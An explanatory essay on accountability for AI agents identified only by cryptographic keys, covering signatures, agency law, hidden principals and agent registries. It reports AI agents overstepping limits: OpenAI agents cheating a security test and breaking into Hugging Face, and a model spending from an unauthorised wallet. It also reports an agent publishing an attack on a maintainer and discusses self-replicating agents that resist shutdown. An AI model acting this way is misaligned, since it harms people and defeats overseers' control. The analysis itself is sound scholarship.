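# Holding an AI agent accountable when it is known only by a cryptographic key and has no legal person behind it

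## What is an agent known only by its key, and what would holding it accountable mean?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that takes actions as well as producing text. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) describes software that perceives its surroundings, reasons, and acts on its own to carry out a user's instructions. Asked for two weeks in Bora Bora, for example, it books and pays for the flights and hotels. Some agents also hold cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers that let them sign messages, contracts and payments. Usually a person or company stands behind the agent, and the key is a technical detail. But sometimes nobody can find that person or company, either because they are hiding or because the agent kept running after its owner abandoned it. The people who deal with the agent then know it only by its key.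 Working out what accountability could mean in that case requires both cryptography and law, which use several of the same words for different things.

### How a keypair works

A keypair is a private key, which its holder keeps secret and uses to sign, and a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. The US government's specification, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology), approves three methods. One of them, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm, is also the method behind accounts on Ethereum, a large public blockchain. It works like this:

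1. To generate the pair, the agent's software starts from some public ingredients: a curve, which for this purpose is a finite set of points with a rule for adding two of them to get a third; a starting point G; and a large number n, the number of copies of G that add up to the curve's zero. The software picks a random whole number d between 1 and n − 1. That is the private key. It then adds up d copies of G, and the result, Q = dG, is the public key.
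2. To sign a message, the software first runs it through a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a number e of fixed length. It picks a fresh secret number k, takes r from the horizontal coordinate of the point kG, and computes s = (e + rd)/k. (All this arithmetic is modulo n, meaning that only remainders after division by n count.) The signature is the pair (r, s).
3. To check the signature, anyone who has the message and Q computes the point (e/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((e + rd)/s)G, which is kG again, so its horizontal coordinate has to match r.

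If someone alters a comma in the contract, e changes and the check fails. The checker never learns d. The scheme's security depends on how hard it is to recover d from Q. A computer can calculate Q from d almost instantly, but calculating d from Q should take longer than anyone can wait.

A valid signature points to the key's holder only if nobody else can work out the private key, and that assumption has recently become less certain. NIST never expected these signature methods to withstand a large quantum computer. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, saw no immediate threat to the public, and said that the newer post-quantum standards do not share the flaws. A few days earlier the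 cryptographer Filippo Valsorda had read guidance from the US National Security Agency as a sign that 256-bit elliptic curves, the kind Ethereum's keys use, may be broken, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Prince*. If Valsorda is right, somebody with the secret method could work out an agent's private key from its public one and sign in its place. For now a valid signature is still good enough evidence of who holds the key for everyday disputes, but it depends on mathematics that people are re-examining.

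The same key can also control money, because on a blockchain a payment is just another signed message. Ethereum is a ledger of balances that many computers keep jointly, with no bank in charge. Its documentation page *Ethereum accounts* explains the need for signatures with a would-be thief, Eve, who broadcasts an instruction to move five units of currency from Alice's account to her own. The network ignores Eve, because the instruction lacks a signature that matches Alice's public key. The account's address is itself a shortened hash of that public key. An ordinary account is therefore under the control of "anyone with the private keys", and the network asks no further question about who that is. (Strictly, a wallet is the application through which someone uses an account, though everyday speech uses the word for both.)

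A human trader's signature and bank account are separate, and the bank has usually checked who the customer is. An agent with a keypair uses one secret number both to sign the contract and to spend the proceeds, and no institution in between has a customer file.

### A name that nobody had to grant

An official records a person's legal name in a birth register and a company's in a company register, and the entry can be traced to that person or company. A public key, by contrast, is derived from a random number. Oettler notes in *Externally Owned Accounts (EOA)* that creating an Ethereum account is free and that anyone can create as many as they like.

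A public key can still serve many of the functions of a name. It is long enough that two parties will in practice never generate the same one, and every signature that verifies against it adds to a single trading history. Engineers have built formal naming systems on this property. *Decentralized identifiers*, by Corella, Chuhan and Wojnas, quotes the web standards body W3C's definition of such a name as a "globally unique persistent identifier that does not require a centralized registration authority". The simplest version, specified by the W3C community group W3C CCG, uses the public key itself as the identifier, with no registry, identity provider or certificate authority. No authority issued the name, so none can revoke it. The holder can use it for as long as they like or replace it with a new one in seconds.

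A key alone does not identify its owner. NIST points out that anyone with a mathematically sound keypair can sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. To rule that out, someone has to bind the key to an identity, for instance through a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the owner. An agent is known only by its key when nobody the other side has reason to trust has done this.

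### Why "AI agent" is not a legal status

A legal person is a human, company or other entity that the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts. Agency law requires both the principal and the agent to be legal persons. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* gives the standard American definition of agency, in which one person agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. DeMott argues that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent because it has no rights or obligations. She classes it as an instrument of its user, like a typewriter or fax machine. If it malfunctions in a way nobody foresaw, she argues, the user's legal position is the same as if a fax machine had malfunctioned.

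The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for the US states, uses the phrase "electronic agent" for programs that start or answer transactions without a human reviewing each step. But the Act's definition of "person" excludes such programs, and its official commentary describes them as tools. The doctrine has changed little in twenty years of progress in AI. The legal scholar Adrian McCullagh, whose abstract Solum (2026) posted in *McCullagh on Silicon Agents*, covers British, Australian and American law and concludes that "AI agent" is a functional and technological label. Today's systems lack legal personality, so they cannot give assent, hold property or bear responsibility. The nearest thing to an exception is an old one from maritime law, in which courts have held ships themselves liable in some cases. DeMott replies that a ship does not choose or instruct "its" lawyer, so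 the liability does not make it a principal.

Desai and Riedl trace the confusion to the word "agent". For computer scientists, an agent is a tool that extends what its user can do, while for lawyers, an agent extends the principal's legal personality. "Owner" is also ambiguous. NIST's standard defines the owner of a keypair as the entity authorized to use the private key, and an entity may be a person, an organization, a device or a process. A running program can therefore be the owner of its key in the engineer's sense, even though it cannot legally own anything, including the money that the key controls.

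People still disagree about whether the law should stay this way, but much less about whether this is the current law.

### The case of key K

Suppose a small firm buys supplies online from an AI agent, which signs the contract with a key, K. The firm pays $300,000 in advance to the wallet that K controls, and nothing arrives. The wallet now holds $40,000, and no one admits to running the agent.

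To hold anyone accountable for this, the firm or a regulator needs someone to name, proof of the act, a rule that assigns liability, a penalty that hurts, and money to pay for the harm.

The first step in holding an agent accountable is naming who acted. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts this question as "Which AI Did It?" and calls the link from an AI's action to a human or company "thin identity". The firm can identify K exactly, but K is not a legal person, so a lawsuit naming K has no defendant. The firm does have stronger proof than many fraud victims, because it holds a signed contract and a public record of the payment. NIST intends digital signatures like the one on the contract to serve as evidence that can convince a third party.

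The lack of a person begins to hurt the firm when the law assigns liability. Suppose a human broker had taken the money and concealed whom she was working for. Desai and Riedl explain that the law would then make her a party to the contract alongside her principal, because a customer who cannot look into the principal's solvency must have been relying on the broker. The rule also gives brokers a good reason to disclose their principals. An AI agent cannot be a party to a contract, so when its principal stays hidden, the firm has no broker to hold liable.

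Penalties, unlike compensation, are meant to deter the next agent, or the next person who launches one, and it is not obvious that the usual methods of deterrence work on software. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may all fail with agents that make uninterpretable decisions at a speed and scale nobody can follow. Desai and Riedl go further and deny that a program registers the threat of a penalty as a person would. Arbel and colleagues disagree, arguing that an agent competent enough to pursue goals will avoid conduct that sets those goals back, whether or not it feels anything. Whether penalties can deter agents is partly an empirical question, and it also depends on whether a penalty can be aimed at the right agent.

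Even if the firm obtained everything in the wallet, it would recover about 13% of its loss and still be $260,000 short. Shutting the agent down would not reduce that shortfall, and an insurance payout would fully compensate the firm without penalizing anyone.

A victim can have some of the five and still lose. DeMott recounts a case from long before AI agents, in which a man emailed CSX Transportation, a railway company, from an address at the domain of another company, Recovery Express. He bought old railcars for scrap and paid with a check for about $116,000, which bounced. The business he traded under had ceased to exist by the time of the lawsuit, so CSX sued Recovery Express. CSX had a name and ample proof, but it lost against Recovery Express because the court found that giving someone an email address does not give him authority to buy railcars. The firm that dealt with K is in a worse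 position than CSX, because an email address at least comes from an identifiable company.

### Known, hidden and absent principals

How many of the five needs the firm can meet depends mostly on who, if anyone, is behind K.

If the principal is known, the case is close to an ordinary one. When an Air Canada chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline did not offer, the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its agents, servants or representatives, but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. If a solvent company acknowledged K, the firm would sue that company, and the signature would be one piece of evidence among others. Knowing the principal does not guarantee payment, though. Arbel and colleagues point out that principals may be dead, outside the court's jurisdiction or judgment-proof, meaning they have too few reachable assets to pay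 what a court awards.

A principal who loses control of an agent still belongs to this group. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents trying to cheat on a security test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This surprised the agents' makers, but everyone knew which company to ask about it.

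A hidden principal exists but cannot be identified from the outside. Arbel and colleagues expect this to be common, because anyone who uses an agent risks liability for what it does and so has a reason to obscure the connection, even without bad intent. A principal can also become hidden by accident. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes to Farrar a task that passes from a human to an agent and on to thousands of subagents, until no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. Desai and Riedl are more hopeful. They think software can require disclosure of the principal before any business is done, and can do so more reliably than fear of liability does among humans. That seems right for marketplaces whose operators insist on disclosure, but it helps less when a firm has already paid an agent without it.

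The remaining possibility is that K has no principal because it belongs to an ownerless agent, one that keeps running though no person or company now directs or owns it. Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, have a scheme that includes such agents. It borrows from medieval English animal law and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. Systems with owners are dogs, some of them pit bulls. Unowned systems are foxes if the risk is low and wolves if it is high. Medieval communities tolerated foxes and killed wolves.

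The scheme is useful, but it groups two different cases together. An agent whose owner is hiding and an agent that has no owner both count as unowned for as long as the search fails, and K's signatures would be identical in either case. The firm has to decide how much to spend on investigators without knowing which case it faces. If the owner is hiding, a search may find someone who has the missing $260,000, and rules that make hiding harder can have an effect. If there is no owner, the search finds nothing, and the firm is left with the $40,000 and whatever it can claim from others involved in the deal, such as a host or an insurer. A hidden owner also has a strong reason to make K look abandoned, so any rule that is more lenient toward ownerless agents would reward the people who are best at hiding.

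## Are there agents with no one behind them?

As of December 2026, no ownerless agent has been publicly confirmed. However, some agents do have hidden principals, and several projects have put agents online that even their makers cannot switch off. Most of the components an agent would need to outlast its owner also exist separately.

### What an agent needs to outlast its owner

Most agents stop running soon after someone stops paying for them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels through which an agent could become independent of a sponsor. At the first level, a sponsor supplies the accounts and computing and can end the agent by shutting down its process. At the second, the agent holds its own money and covers its own costs, but it runs on a single host, which can switch it off even if it has money left. At the third, it can restart on other hosts,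 so it survives as long as new copies appear faster than anyone removes the old ones. At the fourth, it also revises its own methods when platforms change their rules or it loses a source of income. Qu and colleagues think such agents are a near-term possibility but acknowledge that none exists yet.

Of the things such an agent needs, control of its own key is the best established. The usual method relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter. Software can generate a private key inside it, so nobody outside holds a copy. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) treats this control of wallet keys as the basis of an agent's independence. One working example is the agent tee_hee_he. According to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026), the credentials for its social media account and Ethereum wallet originated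 inside such an environment, and no developer could act as the agent during the run. The lockout was meant to be temporary, as the design included a timed recovery window.

Rented computing is also at least partly available. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) points out that some services already sell the use of AI models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account, and concludes that an agent can already pay for its own model use. But many hosts ask customers to identify themselves, and Qu and colleagues list accounts that depend on an identity check among the weak points of a second-level agent.

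The evidence is thinnest on income. Qu and colleagues consider an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least equals what it spends in that period on model use, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a 2025 benchmark of freelance projects on which leading agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time, though agents have improved so much since then that this figure is probably out of date. Both figures leave out costs, and Qu and colleagues know of no thorough benchmark that measures revenue and costs together. The cheapest systems they mention cost roughly a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, which would have used up most of the blog's earnings.

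But an agent that starts out with money can run for a long time without income. At a dollar an hour, the $40,000 left in K's wallet would keep an agent running for about four and a half years. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, observe that an agent on a blockchain freezes when it can no longer pay for its next transaction, and that anyone can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later. So the break-even condition is more useful for estimating how many agents could last indefinitely than for judging whether one abandoned agent could cause trouble for years.

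Nobody has yet shown all of this working together for long without human maintenance. Qu and colleagues report that small errors build up over long tasks and that agents that modify themselves often break things that used to work. But an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, written after the Hugging Face intrusion, says the best current systems may already have every capability on the list.

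### Cases in which someone turned up

The intrusion at Hugging Face had no known principal for several days. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous agent system, but the company did not know which model the system used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own.

Until that announcement, Hugging Face was in a similar position to the firm that paid K, with a detailed record of what the agents had done and no one to hold responsible. OpenAI could come forward because its own security team had noticed the activity. The models had also stayed on OpenAI's computers. The Hyperdimensional essay treats this as the test, because although the agents were "rogue" in that no human had approved what they did, someone could still have found the machines and shut them down.

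A payment record reveals little when an agent uses someone else's wallet, as a smaller incident shows. Grigera Naón (2026), in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal OpenAI model that needed to pay fees on a test version of Ethereum and spent from a wallet it had no permission to use. The tokens were worth little, but the ledger alone would have led an investigator only to the wallet. The connection to the model is public because OpenAI disclosed it.

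The clearest example of a hidden principal is the operator of an agent called MJ Rathbun. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that people use to run their own agents. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a widely used Python charting library, rejected a code change that the agent had submitted. The agent responded by publishing a 1,100-word attack on him. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh called the agent "untraceable". He had reconstructed its activity, which continued at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. This pattern suggested that the activity was automated, but it was no help in identifying the operator. The agent's own statements didn't help either, because in a single comment it mentioned guidance from its operator and also said that it had deployed itself.

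Shambaugh asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Whoever ran it could reply anonymously, but he wanted them to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. Like a signature from K, this would prove only that the sender controlled the agent, without revealing their name.

The operator came forward six days after the attack but remained anonymous. In a follow-up post, preserved in the AI Incident Database (2026) under the same title, Shambaugh quotes the operator describing the agent as "a kind of social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator said they had supervised it with replies of five to ten words and had not read the attack before it appeared. They had also given the agent its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine to prevent leaks of their personal data, and had switched between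 several companies' models so that no one company could see everything the agent did. Such precautions hide an owner very well, even if the owner did not take them to avoid lawsuits.

Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without being told to, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human wrote it and there was never an agent. He found some clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. The agent's account became inactive after he asked the operator to shut it down. Someone is now known to be behind the account, but only because they chose to write to Shambaugh, and the public still doesn't know their name. The case is easier than K's in one respect, because the agent worked through an account on GitHub, a code-hosting platform that could have suspended it.

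People can also pretend to be an autonomous agent. RNWY's *The BasisOS Fraud & Why Agent Accountability Matters* (2026) describes an investment scheme that launched in November 2025, promised "fully autonomous" AI trading with annual returns of up to 800%, and took in more than $500,000. RNWY reports that an engineer inside the project was actually running the fund by hand and imitating an AI. This account comes from a vendor's blog, so it is weaker evidence than the Rathbun case, but the trick is plausible and easy to carry out. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though some of them may only have been prompting real agents. If K's messages describe an autonomous agent, the firm would have to check that too.

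### Why no case yet counts as ownerless

The strongest candidates are agents that nobody can stop. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses "sovereignty" narrowly, to mean that in practice no single party can end the system. The paper treats it as a matter of degree that depends on where the agent runs. An agent on an ordinary cloud service has little sovereignty, because the provider can close the account. The same agent has much more if its key is in a sealed processor and its computing comes from many independent machines that a blockchain coordinates.

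An agent that no one can stop may still have people behind it. Hu and Rong's nearest example of full sovereignty is Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents hold their own funds, issue tokens to support themselves and produce successor agents. They write that even the original developers cannot terminate a running agent or access its keys. But *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025) names the developer, Marvin Tong of the company Phala Network, and describes votes in which holders of a parent agent's tokens decide what its offspring will be like. Anyone harmed by one of these agents could therefore start by contacting Tong.

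The other well-known examples are further from having no owner. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that obtained $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen and inspired a token whose total value peaked at $1 billion. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, is a public figure, and the platform that carried its posts could have suspended it. Freysa was an agent that guarded a prize fund while people tried to talk it into paying out. Hu and Rong consider it sovereign only over that money, within rules its designers had set. A page of the P2P Foundation's *Sovereignty in Machine Intelligence* makes a stronger claim about an agent called Navir, describing it as software that no single entity hosts, owns or controls. The description is promotional and points readers to the website of a project called Moloch Research, so someone is evidently publicizing Navir.

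The literature on agents that outlive their owners is mostly speculative. Hu and Fangting describe three ways an agent can lose its principal: the owner dies, the owner loses the keys, or the agent belongs to a DAO (a group that runs software and funds on a blockchain through members' votes) whose members stop participating. Their account of how this happens is convincing, but the paper centers on a fictional technical standard dated 2035. Hu and Long built a website where people design agents to carry out their wishes after death. Visitors can rehearse with a simulated version, but the site never activates the agents.

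Confirming a real case would be hard because it requires proving that nobody is there. As Hu and Fangting note, nothing on a blockchain marks the moment when an owner disappears, and the wallet goes on paying as before. A death certificate and an unbroken run of signatures after the date of death would be good evidence, but a business partner might still hold a copy of the key. A dead owner also usually leaves heirs or an estate, and they may now own the agent without knowing that it exists. Investigators would probably never look into an ownerless agent that traded quietly and harmed no one. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that such agents are rare.

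### How common are they likely to become?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, expect a future in which some AIs are owned property while similar ones operate on their own. Their main example is a system that raises money to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner's death, and then harms someone. They also expect some AIs to have owners whom nobody can identify. They compare AI agents to ships, whose owners may be hidden behind layers of shell companies in uncooperative countries, and add that an agent built from code by contributors all over the world may be impossible to trace to any one of them. They therefore want ways of dealing with an AI that work even when no responsible owner can be found.

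The prediction about concealment already has support. The Rathbun operator stayed hidden with modest effort, and Arbel and colleagues argue that most people who run agents have some reason to stay hidden. The prediction about death depends on how many agents can pay their own way and how many owners arrange for someone to take over, and nobody has either number. If a million people each ran one agent that could pay its own way, and one in 200 of those people died each year, 5,000 agents a year would lose their owners. With only a few hundred such agents, years might pass between cases.

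Agents with no one behind them may well stay rare, partly because running a capable model costs money every hour. The Hyperdimensional essay predicts that agents competing for freelance work will drive its price down until it barely covers their running costs, though it expects some of them to turn to crime because crime pays better. Builders also want a return. Qu and colleagues compare arrangements in which an agent's copies keep all their earnings with others in which the builder shares the wallet or takes a cut, and they expect the ones that profit the builder to come first. An agent that pays its builder has a beneficiary, who may be traceable through the payments.

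Some people, however, would give up the profit. The essay's author has met several, some of them well funded, who say they intend to release swarms of self-sustaining agents, either as performance art or because they believe software cannot be dangerous. If they follow through, ownerless agents could appear without anyone dying first. Qu and colleagues add that even a few systems that copy themselves and resist removal can do damage out of proportion to their number, as early malware did.

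Leibo and colleagues' expectation would look wrong if wallet-holding agents became common and investigators still found an owner nearly every time they looked hard, or if abandoned agents usually failed within weeks because a service they relied on changed and nobody repaired them. Even one wallet that kept buying computing power long after its owner's documented death, with no heir or partner in control, would support the expectation considerably.

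So far, every agent whose background is known has had a person or company behind it, partly because solved cases are more likely to be written up. Still, the firm that paid K has more reason to think that K's principal is hiding than that K has none, so it has some reason to pay for a search before writing off the missing $260,000.

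## What does a signature prove, and can a key be traced to a person?

The firm that paid K has a contract with a valid signature, so it can conclude that someone or something applied K's private key to exactly that text. The signature alone doesn't prove that a particular agent made the deal, that it acted for a particular person, or that this person had authorized it.

### From the signature to the signer

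The signature is strong evidence of what the contract said, so K's holder can't claim later that it promised fewer goods. The contract's date is less reliable, because a signer can write any date in the text.

The firm also can't rule out theft. A thief who copies a private key leaves the original in place, so the owner may notice nothing until money moves. Sometimes the thief doesn't need to break into a machine. Ethereum's signing method requires a fresh secret number k for every signature. If software uses the same k for two messages with hashes e₁ and e₂, both signatures have the same first half, r, and their second halves are s₁ = (e₁ + rd)/k and s₂ = (e₂ + rd)/k, where d is the private key. Subtracting one from the other gives k = (e₁ − e₂)/(s₁ − s₂), and then d = (s₁k − e₁)/r. Anyone who has the two signed messages can do this calculation. Sony made the same mistake with the key that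 protected its PlayStation 3, and hackers announced in 2010 that they had recovered the key.

Owners also share keys on purpose. A company may load one key into fifty copies of an agent, and a human may sign with a key that everyone assumes is the agent's. The engineer who reportedly ran the BasisOS fund while imitating an AI could have produced valid signatures.

The signature also doesn't identify the model. An AI developer noted in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed Ethereum standard for registering agents, that the language model is not part of the agent's signature. An owner can therefore swap in a model that behaves quite differently and keep the same key. Logs may contain a model's name, but any program can write any name there. Arbel and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approves an illegal network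 connection, and nobody claims it. They warn against assuming that Anthropic gave the instruction, since a user's misconduct or mistake is more likely.

Keys and agents often don't match one to one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every ERC-8004 registration on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, about 173,000 in total. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the registered agents, and one transaction registered 182 agents. An agent's payment address is its owner's address by default, so unless the owner changes it, a payment to that address could be for any of the owner's agents.

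One agent can just as easily trade under a hundred keys. It can prove that two of them belong together by signing a statement with both, but if it chooses to hide the connection, the signatures won't reveal it. A customer who checks K's record will then miss the complaints about the other ninety-nine.

Even if the firm knew which program had signed, it would not know whether anyone had authorized the deal. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The agent then signs something its owner never wanted, even though the program, key and machine are all the right ones. *AID-1* (2026) therefore treats a signature as only one element of a longer chain of trust. It is an individual proposal posted with the IETF, the internet's main standards body, and is not an adopted standard.

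Sgantzos and Ferrara (2026), in *Ricardian-TEA*, make a stronger claim for signatures. In their scheme, the agent, its counterparty and a ledger all sign a receipt for each transaction, and the agent's key stays inside a sealed processor. They offer a proof that none of the three can dispute a valid receipt. They argue that the chance of a successful dispute is at most the chance that someone compromises the processor plus the chance that someone forges a signature, and they treat both as negligible. But their stated assumptions cover only hash functions and signatures, so the proof doesn't show that the processor is unlikely to be compromised. Even an intact processor will sign whatever a deceived agent submits. The receipts would be good evidence of what the parties exchanged, but much weaker evidence of who should answer for it.

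### How the law attributes a signature

American law treats attribution as a question of fact. Under section 9 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, an electronic signature is attributable to a person "if it was the act of the person". A party can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. Under the official commentary, what an electronic agent does is the act of the person using it. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 protects contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie observes that this leaves courts room to decide when attribution is appropriate. Under both statutes, someone has to find a person before K's signature can bind anyone.

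In a civil case, the party relying on the signature ordinarily has to show that its attribution is more likely than not correct. Section 9 contains no presumption that a key's usual holder made a given signature. If the firm finds K's private key on a woman's laptop, that is strong evidence against her. If she says a thief copied the key, a court will want some sign of theft, such as a record of the break-in or an attempt to move the remaining money to safety, but she wins if the evidence ends up evenly balanced.

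The firm may also have to show that the signer had authority. Baker McKenzie distinguishes actual authority, which the principal gave, from apparent authority, which arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead the other side reasonably to believe that the agent has authority. K's own claim to represent a company is therefore very weak evidence, and a page on the company's website listing K as its sales agent would be much stronger.

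The European Union's eIDAS regulation sorts electronic signatures into levels. A court may not reject a signature at any level merely because it is electronic. An "advanced" signature must be uniquely linked to the signatory, be capable of identifying them, make any later change to the document detectable, and be created with signing data that the signatory can, with a high level of confidence, use under their sole control. A "qualified" signature, which has the same legal effect as a handwritten one, also requires a certified device and a certificate from a supervised provider that has checked the signatory's identity. The regulation defines a signatory as a natural person, so companies use electronic seals instead. A qualified seal creates a presumption that the data are intact and that their stated origin is correct.

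K's signature, with no certificate behind it, doesn't even reach the advanced level, because it can't identify anyone. For signatures below the qualified level, national rules of evidence determine who must prove what, and the burden of proof usually falls on the party relying on the signature. A qualified signature can shift that burden to the other side. German courts, for instance, presume that a qualified signature is genuine unless facts raise serious doubts.

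K's signature may be as strong mathematically as a qualified one. The legal difference is that, for a qualified signature, somebody checked a person's identity in advance and kept a record. A company that lets its agent use the company's qualified seal gives customers the benefit of that check.

### Grants of authority and certified chips

Key provenance is the record of who or what generated a key, who authorized it, where it is kept, and who pays for what it controls. Investigators use it to link an agent to a human or company, a link called thin identity. Arbel and colleagues compare making this link to a bank's duty to know its customers. They add that it requires telling AIs apart, because otherwise an investigator may attribute one agent's act to the human or company behind another.

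The most direct record is a delegation chain, a series of signed grants of authority leading from a principal to an agent and on to its subagents. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), a stranger should be able to verify from the chain that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human, and that it has permission for the action. *HDP* (2026) describes how such a chain could work. A digital token records a human's authorization, its limits, and the session it belongs to. Each agent that passes the task on adds a signed entry. Whoever receives the instruction can check every entry with the issuer's public key and the session's identifier.

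Payment companies are building related tools. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate that includes a hash of the transaction's contents, so an agent with a mandate to buy printer paper can't use it to buy gold coins. Visa has a protocol that authenticates agents to merchants.

The agent usually presents the chain, and a careful counterparty keeps a copy. The chain is weakest at the top, where it ends at another public key. A successful check under *HDP* shows that the issuer's key signed the authorization, but the firm still has to find out who the issuer is. An anonymous operator could build a valid chain from one anonymous key to another. A chain also breaks if a subagent omits its entry, or if an agent never had one.

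Grants that expire can also help show whether an agent's owner is still supervising it. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice owns an agent and lets it trade up to $50,000 between two set times. When the grant expires, the record that Alice is the accountable owner remains. Sgantzos and Ferrara worry about "orphaned identities", credentials that stay valid long after anyone has stopped supervising the agent. If Alice had to renew her grant every month, a missed renewal would suggest that she had died or lost interest, a clue that an ordinary wallet doesn't give.

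Hardware can provide another record, because some chips can sign a statement about which program they are running, using a key that the manufacturer has certified. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), also an individual draft, would tie each agent's identity to a chip whose key nobody can extract or copy. A thousand identities would then require a thousand devices, which should make mass-producing them expensive. But the draft accepts virtual security chips, which are software, and it admits agents with no hardware at all at a lower level of trust.

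The manufacturer's certificate identifies a chip, and perhaps its model, but normally not the customer. If the chip is in a data center, the operator knows who rented the machine. There may be no such record for a secondhand computer in someone's garage.

### Registries, and whether ERC-8004 requires a human sponsor

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed public registries on Ethereum and similar blockchains where agents could find each other and look up each other's reputations. The first draft required an agent to register a web domain and an address. The only check on registration was that the request came from that address. The draft left users to verify that the domain belonged to the agent.

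The later draft, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, doesn't require a human sponsor either. Anyone can register an agent by calling a function named "register", one version of which takes no information. The registry then issues a digital token, whose holder is the agent's "owner". The accompanying file has fields for a name, a description, a picture and the agent's online addresses, but none for a responsible human or company. The owner can be just another key, and can transfer the token to someone else. In the version now running, as Xiong and colleagues describe it, setting a new payment address requires a signature proving control of that address, and transferring the token clears the old one. These checks guard against misdirected payments, but they don't identify anyone.

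ERC-8004 doesn't require an agent to be linked to a person, though owners may volunteer a company's domain or another identifier. Concordium, which sells a competing product, therefore goes too far in *The ERC-8004 Accountability Gap* when it describes "200k AI agents with zero human linkage". Many of the entries also don't lead to a working agent. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file with at least one live service for only 3% of registered agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base, or roughly 12,000 agents in total.

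The registry's reputation scores can't replace a sponsor. The software blocks an agent's owner from rating it through addresses the owner has declared, but not through undeclared ones. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation at about five cents on Ethereum and under half a cent on the other two chains. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the chain, as apparent fakes acting in coordination.

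*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent with transferable credentials can keep its money and abilities while discarding its reputation and liabilities. The paper proposes non-transferable credentials. These would help with honest record-keeping, but an owner could still give someone else the private key, and the credential would appear not to have moved.

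A post in the same forum thread on *ERC-8004* suggests an add-on that would make a regulated asset's software look up an agent's principal in a registry of mandates before the agent transfers the asset, without relying on the key that signed the transfer. This would supply what the basic registry lacks if the mandate registry's operator checks its entries.

Other designs start with the responsible party. Companies already use a code called the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) in financial reporting in more than 100 jurisdictions. *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity* (Kech, 2026) explains that a digital version, the verifiable LEI, lets a counterparty check by computer which organization a person or system represents, and with what authority. Kech runs the foundation behind the identifier, so he has an interest in its success, and the agent demonstration he describes is a prototype.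 The approach suits companies that want customers to know them, but it would do little about someone like the Rathbun operator.

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose instead that the company running an AI system issue the IDs. Each ID would attach to an "instance", roughly a single chat session, because two sessions of the same system can behave very differently. The ID could include past incidents, safety certificates, and links to the instance that created this one and to any instances it created. In their example, a scammer's agent launches many subagents to make phone calls, and the phone company logs each subagent's ID. After victims complain, the police follow the links back to the original agent and ask the companies that ran the agents for their records. Chan and colleagues concede that IDs might only save time in this case, since the police could also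 trace internet addresses.

Chan and colleagues also describe ways to cheat. An attacker can alter an ID in transit, forge one, or attach somebody else's genuine ID to a different agent. Signatures and secure connections help against all of these, but users can still lend their IDs. A user can also break the link between two sessions by copying text by hand from one to the other. They therefore advise investigators not to treat an ID as sole or conclusive evidence, partly to protect innocent people whose IDs someone has misused. They leave to future work how people who run agents on their own machines would get IDs. This is a serious omission for tracing keys like K, because those people have the most freedom to hide.

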